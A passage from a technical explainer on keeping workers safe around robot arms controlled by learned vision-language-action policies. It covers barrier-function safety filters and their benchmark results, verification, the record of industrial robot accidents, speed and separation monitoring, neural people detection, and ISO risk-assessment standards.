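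rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The constant γ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. If the margin always shrinks as fast as allowed, it equals h(0) × e^(−γt) after a time t, which approaches zero without reaching it. With γ at 2 per second, the margin takes at least 0.35 seconds to halve, however small it is. Some earlier barrier conditions did not let the margin shrink at all, which would keep the arm from approaching anything.

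While the hand is still, the gap shrinks at the gripper's approach speed, so the condition becomes:

approach speed ≤ γ × h

| Gap to the hand | Permitted approach, γ = 2 per second | Permitted approach, γ = 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.4 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 cm | 0.02 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

An arm moving at half a metre per second begins to slow when the hand is 25 centimetres away if γ is 2, but only when it is 5 centimetres away if γ is 10.

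The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's command:

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to approach speed of u ≤ γ × h

Here u is the gripper's velocity. With a single obstacle, the filter subtracts the excess approach speed and leaves the rest of the motion unchanged. Suppose the policy commands 0.3 metres per second toward a hand 5 centimetres away and 0.4 metres per second sideways. With γ at 2, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.1 metres per second and keeps the sideways motion, so the gripper moves past the hand. With several obstacles, each adds a constraint, and a standard solver finds the solution.

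The hand's speed counts toward the limit on how fast the gap between hand and gripper may shrink. At 5 centimetres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second, so if the hand approaches at 0.3, the arm has to back away at 0.2. A filter that ignored the hand's speed would let the arm advance at 0.1, and the gap would close at 0.4.

The condition also helps after an error. Suppose the engineer defines the margin as the gap minus a 3-centimetre buffer, and a bad measurement lets the gripper come to 2 centimetres from the hand. The margin is then −1 centimetre, and the filter makes the arm retreat at 2 centimetres per second or more.

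Barrier functions are one kind of filter. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists others, including filters that switch to a backup policy when they cannot show that the arm could recover from a command, and filters that solve a short planning problem for every command.

### Tests on SafeLIBERO

A barrier function needs distances, but a VLA works from images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS that obtains distances from camera data. At the start of a task, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, identifies the object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. Software encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, or stretched spheres, and calculates h from the separation between them. The filter takes about a third of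 a millisecond per command.

Hu and colleagues also built the benchmark SafeLIBERO by adding household objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO. The obstacle stands either near the target or directly in the arm's path, and the object positions vary across 1,600 simulated trials. When the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of trials without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent. Task success rose from 50.9 to 68.1 per cent, partly because the arm without AEGIS often knocked over obstacles that then blocked its target. When the gripper could also rotate, success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

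AEGIS protects only the gripper, and only from one object. VLPSA (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. It divides the workspace into small cells and marks those that contain an obstacle. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero at every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter uses this function as h and applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

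VLPSA raised collision avoidance from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. Without the points on the held object, it reached only 76.7 per cent, which suggests that a filter at the bench should cover the pump housing as well as the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues also reran AEGIS under their own test conditions. AEGIS had three times as many collisions as VLPSA but completed more tasks. The two filters completed tasks without a collision at similar rates, 54.4 per cent for AEGIS and 52.1 per cent for VLPSA.

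In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address obstacles that move after the task begins. Their filter, KNOWS, uses one of the VLA's attention heads, a component that weights parts of the image by relevance. They found a head in π0.5 that reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to approach. KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle and updates their positions at each step. Reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond.

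In the tests with moving obstacles, the collision rate averaged 76 per cent without a filter, 71 per cent with a filter that kept the obstacle's starting position, and 27 per cent with KNOWS. Filtering with an outdated obstacle position therefore gave almost no protection. KNOWS did worse than the simpler filter on some tasks with fixed obstacles, where there was nothing to update.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the AEGIS approach with five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle by following points in the camera image. The table compares the filters, all used with π0.5. Each research group defined a collision somewhat differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

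| Filter | Tested by | Obstacles | Collision-free trials, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, no rotation | Hu and colleagues | Fixed | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| AEGIS, with rotation | Hu and colleagues | Fixed | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| AEGIS | Wilkinson and colleagues | Fixed | 23.1% → 73.0% | 49.1% → 68.1% |
| VLPSA | Wilkinson and colleagues | Fixed | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
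| KNOWS | Park and colleagues | Moving | 23.8% → 73.1% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Five ellipsoids | Agarwal | Mostly moving | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

These obstacles are simulated objects, not people. Agarwal's obstacles move at 5 centimetres per second, far slower than a worker reaching for a housing. Even the best filter allowed a collision in about one trial in eleven. That rate may be tolerable when the arm hits milk cartons, but it would be unacceptable for collisions with a worker's hands unless the arm were harmless on contact.

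There is less evidence from real arms. Agarwal ran a small arm past a hand-carried bottle or box, and the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues ran VLPSA on a Franka arm with a policy that had been trained to put a banana in a bowl with no obstacles present. In one continuous run, the arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The value of h stayed positive throughout, but the filter calculates h from its own map, so a positive value does not rule out contact with something the sensors missed. The paper gives no collision rate for these runs.

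### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the AEGIS gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the object and the gripper. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. Agarwal's experiments suggest that perception is not always the main cause. In one set of trials with an obstacle that moved 30 centimetres, the collision rate with the filter was 22.4 per cent. When the filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and true motion, the rate was still 18.4 per cent. Other errors remained because the filter only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move and does not cover the elbow. The benchmark also counts any displacement of the obstacle above 1 millimetre as a collision.

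Some perception errors result from the design. VLPSA discards sensor readings within a few centimetres of the arm so that it doesn't mistake the arm for an obstacle. It also clears its map inside boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it, because otherwise the arm could not reach them. At the bench, those boxes would enclose the tray and the worker's palm. A hand reaching into the tray could be missing from the map where the gripper is most likely to trap it. KNOWS has a similar problem because it exempts the target, which at the handover would be the worker's hand.

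A filter that depends on the policy's perception can also fail when the policy does. Suppose the policy fails to avoid a hand once in 14 times, and the filter misses a hand once in four. If those failures are independent, both occur together once in 56 times. With five hands in the arm's path per shift, the arm would hit one about every 11 shifts. If the same blind spot causes both failures, the arm could hit a hand about every three shifts, as if there were no filter. Giving the filter a separate sensor would make the failures more independent.

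The proof also needs a correct model of the arm's motion. Most of these filters assume the gripper or joints move exactly as commanded. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) examines this arrangement, in which a tracking controller has to make the real robot follow a simplified model. Soft, low-geared arms follow commands less closely. AthenaZero's average error of 12 millimetres under load would use up much of a 2-centimetre buffer. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), disturbances weaken the guarantee, so the system is only guaranteed to stay within a relaxed version of the safe set. The buffer must therefore be larger than the worst tracking error.

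Finally, the motors must be able to carry out the corrected command, but the basic optimisation in Ames and colleagues' paper places no limit on it. AEGIS and Agarwal's filter both set γ to 10 per second, which would let an arm moving at 1 metre per second come within 10 centimetres of a hand before slowing. The bench arm needs 11.4 centimetres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the hand even with perfect perception. At half a metre per second, the same setting would start to slow the arm 5 centimetres from the hand, and the arm needs only 3.2 centimetres to stop.

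A hand can approach so fast that no command satisfies both the filter and the arm's speed limit. If a hand approaches at 1 metre per second from 5 centimetres away, the filter with γ at 2 requires the arm to retreat at 0.9 metres per second, but the safety controller in the bench example allows only 0.25. KNOWS then commands a stop. Agarwal's software sends the policy's original command, so the filter gives no protection when the danger is greatest. The survey *Physical AI* lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements for a safety filter. At the bench, that fallback should be a stop, followed by the collision reaction if contact occurs.

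### Blocked handovers and stuck arms

A filter based on distance alone would prevent the handover. With γ at 2, the gripper needs at least 1.8 seconds to move from 20 centimetres to half a centimetre from a still palm, and it never reaches the palm. If the filter accounts for the hand's speed, the arm backs away from a worker who reaches for the housing.

One solution is to replace the distance limit with limits on speed and force in the last few centimetres, so that the arm may touch the palm but not hurt it. The speed limit calculated earlier for a trapped hand, about a quarter of a metre per second, would suit that zone. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, a learned filter that receives the safety rule as a written instruction. The filter reduced collisions, but when it worked from images, collision rates stayed high on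 two tasks, Safe Grab and Safe Wipe.

The arm can also get stuck. Suppose the worker's hand is directly between the gripper and the palm, and the policy keeps commanding the arm straight ahead. The filter removes the forward motion, and because the command has no sideways motion, the arm stops. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes the general problem, which is that the optimisation can create resting points where the robot settles instead of reaching its goal. The filter can't find a way around the hand, as a motion planner could, because it adjusts only the next command.

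The arm often got stuck in the benchmark. In Agarwal's tests with fixed obstacles, the share of trials in which the arm avoided the obstacle but did not finish the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent when the filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. In one group of tasks with a varying target object, VLPSA lowered success from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent, although the share of tasks completed without a collision nearly doubled. The filter can also create unfamiliar inputs, which learned policies handle badly. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle could take the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as high above the table, where it behaved erratically.

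A stationary arm is usually safe, but people are tempted to weaken a filter that often stops work. Hobbs and colleagues describe this problem in an aircraft system that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had lost consciousness. The system's requirements ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and this ranking proved critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot in a study of the system's development and deployment indicated that pilots would probably switch it off after a single false recovery. A technician at the bench might likewise raise γ until the arm stopped pausing, without measuring the distance it needs to brake.

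### Training the policy to respect limits

A developer can also train the policy itself to avoid unsafe behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe SafeVLA, which adds safety constraints while training a VLA by reinforcement learning. In this kind of constrained training, the developer limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour, and the training procedure increases the penalty for it whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Training on demonstrations that avoid obstacles has a similar aim.

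The resulting policy needs no extra computation at run time, and it can learn to plan a route around a hand instead of stopping in front of it. But a limit on the average does not bound any single movement. If the limit were one collision per thousand deliveries, a bench arm making 500 deliveries a shift could meet the limit and still hit the worker every second shift. The policy also has to generalise to hazards absent from its training. Wilkinson and colleagues note that such training becomes less effective when the layout changes or an obstacle has an unfamiliar shape.

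Kan and colleagues trained a planner on corrections to its own mistakes, and this training prevented many collisions without a filter. Training and filtering work well together, because a policy that already avoids hands triggers the filter less often and is less likely to get stuck.

### Verifying the network

Verification means trying to prove that a network will not output an unsafe command for any input in a given range, including untested inputs. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and existing tools handle only networks far smaller than a VLA.

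Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, get around this limit by splitting the policy in two. A large network interprets the images and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small network. The small network also receives direct safety measurements, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the action. It has only two layers of 32 units, so a verifier can analyse it. One rule to prove is that the robot never drives forward when the lasers detect something close ahead. The proof has to hold for every possible list of numbers from the large network, so it still applies if that network misinterprets the scene.

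The verifier marks the inputs for which it can prove the rule holds. During operation, a shield checks the remaining inputs and replaces unsafe actions. The researchers tested the method in a simple simulated arena and on two simulated mobile robots.

| Task | Inputs certified safe | Rule violations, without and with shield | Task success, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arena | 99.4% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
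| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The certificate is statistical, as the verifier is designed to mislabel at most 0.5 per cent of the certified inputs, with 99.99 per cent confidence. On a real indoor robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with collisions in 27.8 per cent of runs without it. Eighteen runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 15 per cent.

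An arm at a bench is harder to verify than these robots, which chose among three or four fixed moves. It has six or more joints with continuous speeds, and the share of certified inputs may fall as the number of measurements grows. The rule also has to refer to something a simple sensor can measure. A verified network could keep the gripper from lowering when a distance sensor detects something 5 centimetres below it, but the same reading could come from a housing in the tray or a hand resting on top of it.

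## Keeping people at a distance or detecting them in time

A programmed industrial arm seldom needs to distinguish a hand from a workpiece, because a fence keeps people out of its reach. The gate usually has an interlock, a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. Anyone going inside should also lock out the robot by isolating its power and putting a personal lock on the power switch, so that nobody else can restart it. A fence works for an arm of any weight or speed, whether a program or a learned policy controls it, but it doesn't protect someone who is inside while the arm still has power.

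### The accident record

In January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton automated vehicles with mechanical arms moved parts on and off the shelves. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that the inventory system had a fault and Williams had to fetch parts by hand. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals later wrote that Williams went in to investigate a malfunction. A vehicle that was still running hit him from behind and killed him. The machine kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies his death as the country's first robot-related death.

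Posch describes two later deaths in which the worker got past a safety barrier. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. He then started the arm by accident, and his colleagues did not know how to switch it off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

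Layne, who works at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched a national register of fatal injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. In 34 cases the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 it hit the worker while moving under its own power. Workers were doing maintenance in 24 cases. The register describes the task in 17 of these cases, and 12 of those 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

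Maintenance accounted for 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. Descriptions in the register could be longer from 2011, so better records may explain part of the rise. Only about ten of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, so the number of victims who had passed a guard cannot be counted reliably.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined South Korean records of 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, which include injuries as well as deaths. Maintenance accounted for 43 per cent of the accidents and installation or preparation for 11 per cent. The other 46 per cent happened during operation, mostly in abnormal tasks such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. In 52 per cent of the accidents, the robot caught or crushed part of the body, and hands and fingers were the most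 common injury site. Clamping, the worst case in the collision calculations, is therefore also a common cause of injury.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour and want risk assessments to cover the operator's psychology. That is reasonable, but if a machine jams regularly, people regularly have a reason to go inside. An assessor can predict that some will skip the lockout, and can reduce the number of entries by making jams rarer.

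The largest set of injury data comes from Ohio's workers' compensation system. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved a week or less away from work. Claims fell by 51 per cent over the period. The robot had a cage in 150 cases and no cage in 336. The other 590 claim descriptions did not mention a cage.

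These figures do not show that uncaged robots are more dangerous, because nobody counted how many of each kind were in use. The claims also include falls and back strains, and in 202 cases the robot had no power. Suresh and colleagues class three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but they applied that label to tasks such as welding and assembly, so the label probably covers many conventional arms.

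*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examines severe injuries reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23, which mainly resulted in fractures of the legs and feet. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, which is harder than detecting that a person has entered a room.

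Some accidents involve a robot that does something unexpected. OSHA lists a case in which an arm moved erratically during programming and hit the operator. In a lawsuit over the death of Wanda Holbrook, a worker in Michigan, her husband alleged that a robot had entered a neighbouring section where it should never have been, according to Courthouse News. In many other cases, the robot ran as programmed. Whoever wrote the program could predict its motion, but the worker clearing a jam saw a stationary arm and couldn't tell that it was about to restart and had no means of detecting anyone nearby.

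These data provide almost no evidence about learned policies. They end between 2017 and 2022, and Layne notes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. A learned arm that retries failed grasps needs the same lockout because it can also restart without warning.

### Speed and separation monitoring

A fence would prevent the handover at the bench. The usual alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and a safety function slows or stops the robot as that distance shrinks. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, note that external observer systems built into the workcell provide this function. The arm can therefore be an ordinary one with no sense of touch.

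The robot has to come to rest before the person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 sets the minimum distance, and the method is now part of ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. Fraunhofer's *User Manual* (2021) for a planning tool writes out the formula. If both speeds stay constant until the robot brakes, it becomes:

distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

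Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot and v_r is the robot's speed toward the person. T_r is the reaction time, from detection until the brakes engage, and T_s is the braking time. The person keeps walking during both. The robot travels at full speed during the reaction time and then covers the braking distance S_s. C is the intrusion distance, or how far a body part can reach past the sensor before being detected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

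The standard ISO 13855 sets the person's speed at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand, as Ding and colleagues explain. The bench example assumes that the sensor and safety controller together react in 0.1 seconds and that the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, as before. *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, a study of people sharing a workspace with a small arm, gives plausible values for the remaining terms, with 8 centimetres for the intrusion distance and 2 centimetres for each position error. The last column adds 0.2 seconds of processing delay, which a slow neural network could cause.

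| Part of the distance | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 1 m/s, 0.2 s extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking at 1.6 m/s | 32 cm | 48 cm | 80 cm |
| Arm before braking | 5 cm | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Arm while braking | 2.5 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Intrusion distance | 8 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| Position errors | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Total | 52 cm | 80 cm | 132 cm |

The extra delay adds 0.2 × (1.6 + 1), or 0.52 metres, because the person and the arm both keep moving while the network computes. A faster network can therefore save more floor space than better brakes. In the last column, brakes that stopped the arm instantly would save only 0.42 metres, made up of the 0.10 metres the arm travels while braking and the 0.32 metres the person walks in that time.

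The assumed walking speed matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that a person approaches at no more than 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With the paper's arm speed of 0.3 metres per second, reaction time of 0.08 seconds and braking time of 0.15 seconds, the formula gives a distance of about 35 centimetres, compared with 53 centimetres at the standard walking speed.

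The seated worker's hands are almost always within half a metre of the gripper, so an arm that followed this formula would hardly move all shift. Slowing the arm would not solve the problem, because even when it is barely moving, the minimum distance is 28 centimetres: 16 for how far the person can move during the reaction time, and the rest for other allowances. As with the distance filter, the handover has to rely on limits on speed and force.

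Separation monitoring is still useful at the bench when the worker steps away. The arm could restock the tray at 1 metre per second while nobody is within 80 centimetres, then slow to a quarter of a metre per second, the limit for a trapped hand, when the worker returns.

### Fixed and moving zones

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) examines cells in which laser scanners detect people near the arm. The arm stops when someone enters an inner protective field and slows when someone enters the surrounding warning field. Within the warning field, its speed increases linearly with the person's distance. If the protective field ended at 0.5 metres and the warning field at 1.5, the arm would move at half speed when a person stood 1 metre away. The researchers track where people stand, then use the data to propose new fields and compare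 their cost, cycle time and use of space.

A zone can also move with the arm. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), software surrounds each link with a sphere whose size increases with the robot's speed, and recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds. Production took 11 per cent longer than it would have with no safety interventions, but less time than with a conventional method that adjusts speed according to distance. If a person enters just after one calculation, the wait for the next can add as much as 26 centimetres to the separation needed at the higher arm speed in the table.

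An engineer can work out in advance the zone people must stay out of around a programmed arm. Fraunhofer's tool simulates the arm's cycle, calculates the required distance at each moment and draws the combined area on the floor. It uses the manufacturer's braking data, which typically cover a few combinations of speed, payload and extension. The area can be narrow where the arm moves slowly or away from people.

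A learned policy has no fixed cycle to simulate, and the arm's current speed does not reliably predict its speed a tenth of a second later. For an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, the formula gives a required distance of 39 centimetres. If the policy then accelerates the arm toward the person at the same rate as it can brake, the arm reaches 0.75 metres per second before braking begins, and the required distance rises to 63 centimetres. The monitor therefore has to use the highest speed the arm could reach before braking begins. A rated speed limit keeps that speed low, which makes the zone smaller and any impact gentler.

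Humanoids need much more room. Ding and colleagues placed a light curtain at the open side of their humanoid's cell. The curtain is a row of beams that triggers a stop when something breaks one. The required clearance includes an intrusion distance of 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With a 30-millimetre curtain and their worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, a walking person would need 1.9 metres of clearance. A humanoid walking toward the curtain at half a metre per second could add half a metre, so the researchers restricted its route and speed. They call the result a bounded estimate rather than a certified distance because the stopping time depends on the balancing policy.

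### Using neural networks to detect people

Laser scanners, light curtains and pressure-sensitive floor mats detect that something is present but generally cannot identify it. A scanner sweeping horizontally at ankle height also misses an arm reaching over the top, so the intrusion distance in the formula is increased to compensate. Cameras with neural networks could locate the arm itself and ignore a passing cart, reducing both missed hands and unnecessary stops, if they recognise people reliably.

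Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a factory-arm prototype built with another Fraunhofer institute. Its cameras distinguish people from automated vehicles. The arm runs at full speed while a person is in the first zone, slows when they enter the second and stops when they enter the third. It keeps its speed when a vehicle enters these zones. Conventional motion detection provides a second check for people who are partly hidden or who look unfamiliar, such as someone in protective gear.

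The motion check could miss a person who is standing still. The system could also miss a moving person if the network mistakes them for a vehicle and the system uses that label to dismiss the motion. Fraunhofer IKS claims that detection is reliable even in difficult conditions but gives no error rates. It describes the safety of AI components as an open issue and wants advice on it from certification bodies.

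NVIDIA, which makes the chips that run many of these networks, offers a broader system called Halos for Robotics. One part uses a network to detect and track people and vehicles through cameras mounted around the building. Separate software combines the reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late. A simple program with a fixed set of states then determines whether the robot should stop, slow down or continue. That program runs on a part of the chip with its own power and clock, isolated from the main processor.

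Another component, the Safety AI Monitor, checks whether the network's input is reliable. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections, image faults and scenes unlike those in the training data, such as a warehouse after the lights have dimmed. When it detects a problem, the robot falls back on its onboard safety functions. But a network can miss a person in an ordinary image, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs isn't designed to catch that error. NVIDIA gives no figures for missed people or missed warnings.

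NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors can mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which makes it crawl or stop. When the cameras show no workers in the loading area and the forklift is inside the trailer, the system switches off the forklift's onboard protection and restores it when a worker enters.

Missing a person is much more serious in this arrangement because the conventional protection stays switched off, whereas it would keep working if the network could only add stops. NVIDIA says the inspection body TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, but that does not establish how often the finished system would overlook someone. The functional safety rating of the chip's isolated part covers hardware faults, not a network's failure to recognise a crouching worker.

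Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, depends on detection most heavily of all. Agility designed it to work near people without the barriers used around earlier models, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports. AI software and new sensors are meant to detect people nearby and make the robot stop or sit down if necessary, and lights and sounds warn people before it moves. Agility has a commercial motive for removing the barriers. One of its executives said that a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots.

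Agility Robotics defines "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance. Because this requires separation, it would not cover handing a housing to a seated worker. The detection functions run on an NVIDIA computer inside the robot. Agility also says that developers must measure how well detection networks perform, find out why they fail, and keep monitoring them after deployment for conditions nobody anticipated.

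Agility has published its aims, but evidence of how well the detection works is harder to find. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but its earlier models worked behind barriers, so their hours provide little evidence of how well the robots detect people at close range. NVIDIA says Agility is using its inspection laboratory ahead of final third-party certification, and Claims Journal's launch report mentions no certificate. The report warns that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

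### General vision-language models as monitors

A developer might also ask a general vision-language model whether a robot is about to hit someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests how well such models can judge this. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm follows a person through a home or moves objects alongside one. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers do not depend on human judgement.

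The models received images from three moments in each clip and did two tasks. The first was to classify the robot as operating safely, touching the surroundings or touching the person. The second was to predict whether either kind of collision was about to happen. Each task used 450 clips, 150 for each of the three possible answers.

The researchers scored the answers by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's reports that were correct with the share of real cases it found, and macro-F1 averages the three classes. GPT-5.5 achieved the best result on either task, 56 per cent, on the first task with extra cameras beside the robot and person. A human expert reached 74 per cent.

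False alarms were common. With colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 predicted a collision in 77 per cent of near misses, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64 per cent and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 in 34 per cent. The human expert, who had the extra views, did so in 22 per cent. Across all the tests, the models correctly identified 57 per cent of imminent collisions with a person and 34 per cent of those with the surroundings. Adding depth images did not reliably help. An overhead map of the robot's and person's paths cut false alarms sharply but made the models worse at recognising contact that was already happening.

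Even a correct warning could come too late. The clips of imminent collisions with people ended 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. The bench arm, moving at 1 metre per second, needs 0.3 seconds to react and stop, not counting the time a large model takes to compute its answer.

These results are good evidence against relying on the tested models as the only monitor, but weaker evidence about Digit 5 or PROTECT, because a dedicated detector has the easier task of determining whether a person is within a certain distance. Wang and colleagues also used still images from three moments instead of continuous video, and newer general models have since appeared. The human expert's errors show that some clips did not contain enough visual information to determine the answer.

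### Whether AI belongs in a safety function

Michael Bearman, the safety officer of the warehouse-robot company Vecna Robotics, argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that a separate system with defined, verifiable logic should decide when a robot stops, because nobody fully understands how a neural network will behave in every situation. He accepts AI for navigation and route planning. A light curtain can be designed to switch the robot off if the curtain breaks, but a network that overlooks a worker produces the same output as it does for an empty aisle, so it has no comparable way to fail safely.

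PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If people approach a robot 20 times an hour and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the detector can miss at most one approach in 20 million. A network usually gets several images of each approach, but an unusual coat or posture may cause the same error in every one.

NVIDIA argues that traditional safety equipment suits structured environments and stops working well as robots move out of cages. The company sells the alternative, but a forklift working inside a trailer does present a real difficulty, because a sensor that treats every wall as a possible person makes the machine nearly useless. People then have a reason to switch the protection off, as pilots might have done with an aircraft safety system that intervened too often. The severe-injury reports also support NVIDIA's argument, since conventional area sensors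 are poorly suited to detecting individual fingers and hands.

One of Bearman's own examples also shows that a simple, verifiable system with fixed rules responds only to the hazards its designers thought to include. In 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Bearman uses the case to argue for assessing each site before installation, because the safety system did not account for the robot's cargo.

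The two sides' designs differ less than their slogans. NVIDIA also leaves the final decision to a simple program on isolated hardware, and the network supplies information about where people are. The sides still disagree about whether that information can ever justify removing a conventional protection. Using a network to add a stop or a slowdown requires much less proof than using it to remove a protection, because the worst effect is usually lost time, unless the robot could fall or trap someone by stopping. Using a network to permit higher speed or switch off a scanner requires evidence that it almost never misses a person, and none of these companies has published such evidence in the accounts of their systems.

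At the bench, a network could slow the arm when the worker's face comes close or a hand enters the tray, while the rated speed and force limits apply whatever the cameras show. If the network missed a hand, the arm might hit it, but the limits were set to make such contact tolerable. They would not give the same protection around a forklift, because its mass makes even a slow collision dangerous, or around a humanoid, which might fall on someone. If those machines work without barriers or conventional sensors, people's safety depends directly on how reliably the network detects them.

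## Testing the robot and meeting the safety standards

The rated speed and force limits at the bench protect the worker only if someone has chosen the right values and checked them on the finished robot. This is usually the job of an integrator, a company that combines an arm, a gripper and control software into a working installation. The main standard is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery, and part 2 covers it once an integrator has built it into an application (ISO, 2025).

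A manufacturer can show that an arm meets part 1, but nobody can sell an arm that already meets part 2 for the bench job. An integrator can validate an application as collaborative, but not an arm by itself. For a robot run by a neural network, the application includes the network, which the arm's manufacturer may never have seen.

### Listing the hazards

The integrator begins with a risk assessment, which lists what the robot will do, who could be near it and how it could hurt them. Part 2 applies from design to disposal and includes any misuse the integrator can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025). Such misuse would include a worker at the bench reaching into the tray to straighten a housing while the arm is moving.

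The integrator can step through the programmed arm's cycle and note each place where the arm could hit or trap someone. Suppose this gives six contacts: a hand under the gripper at the tray, a hand between the housing and the bench top, a blow to the forearm, chest or face during the carry, and a press against the palm at the handover. The list stays complete until someone edits the program or rearranges the bench.

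A VLA accepts any written instruction, so an arm meant to pass housings to a worker could also be told to pass a scraper, whose sharp edge the assessment did not cover. The integrator can restrict the system to a few stored instructions. Some policies carry out a familiar task regardless of the instruction, so the integrator also has to keep other tools out of the arm's reach. These measures limit the tasks and objects to assess, but the arm can still take many different paths to the worker's palm.

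ISO 13849-1 combines three judgements about each hazard into a required performance level.

| Possible injury | Exposure | Person can usually avoid it | Person can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or brief | PL a | PL b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | PL b | PL c |
| Serious | Rare or brief | PL c | PL d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | PL d | PL e |

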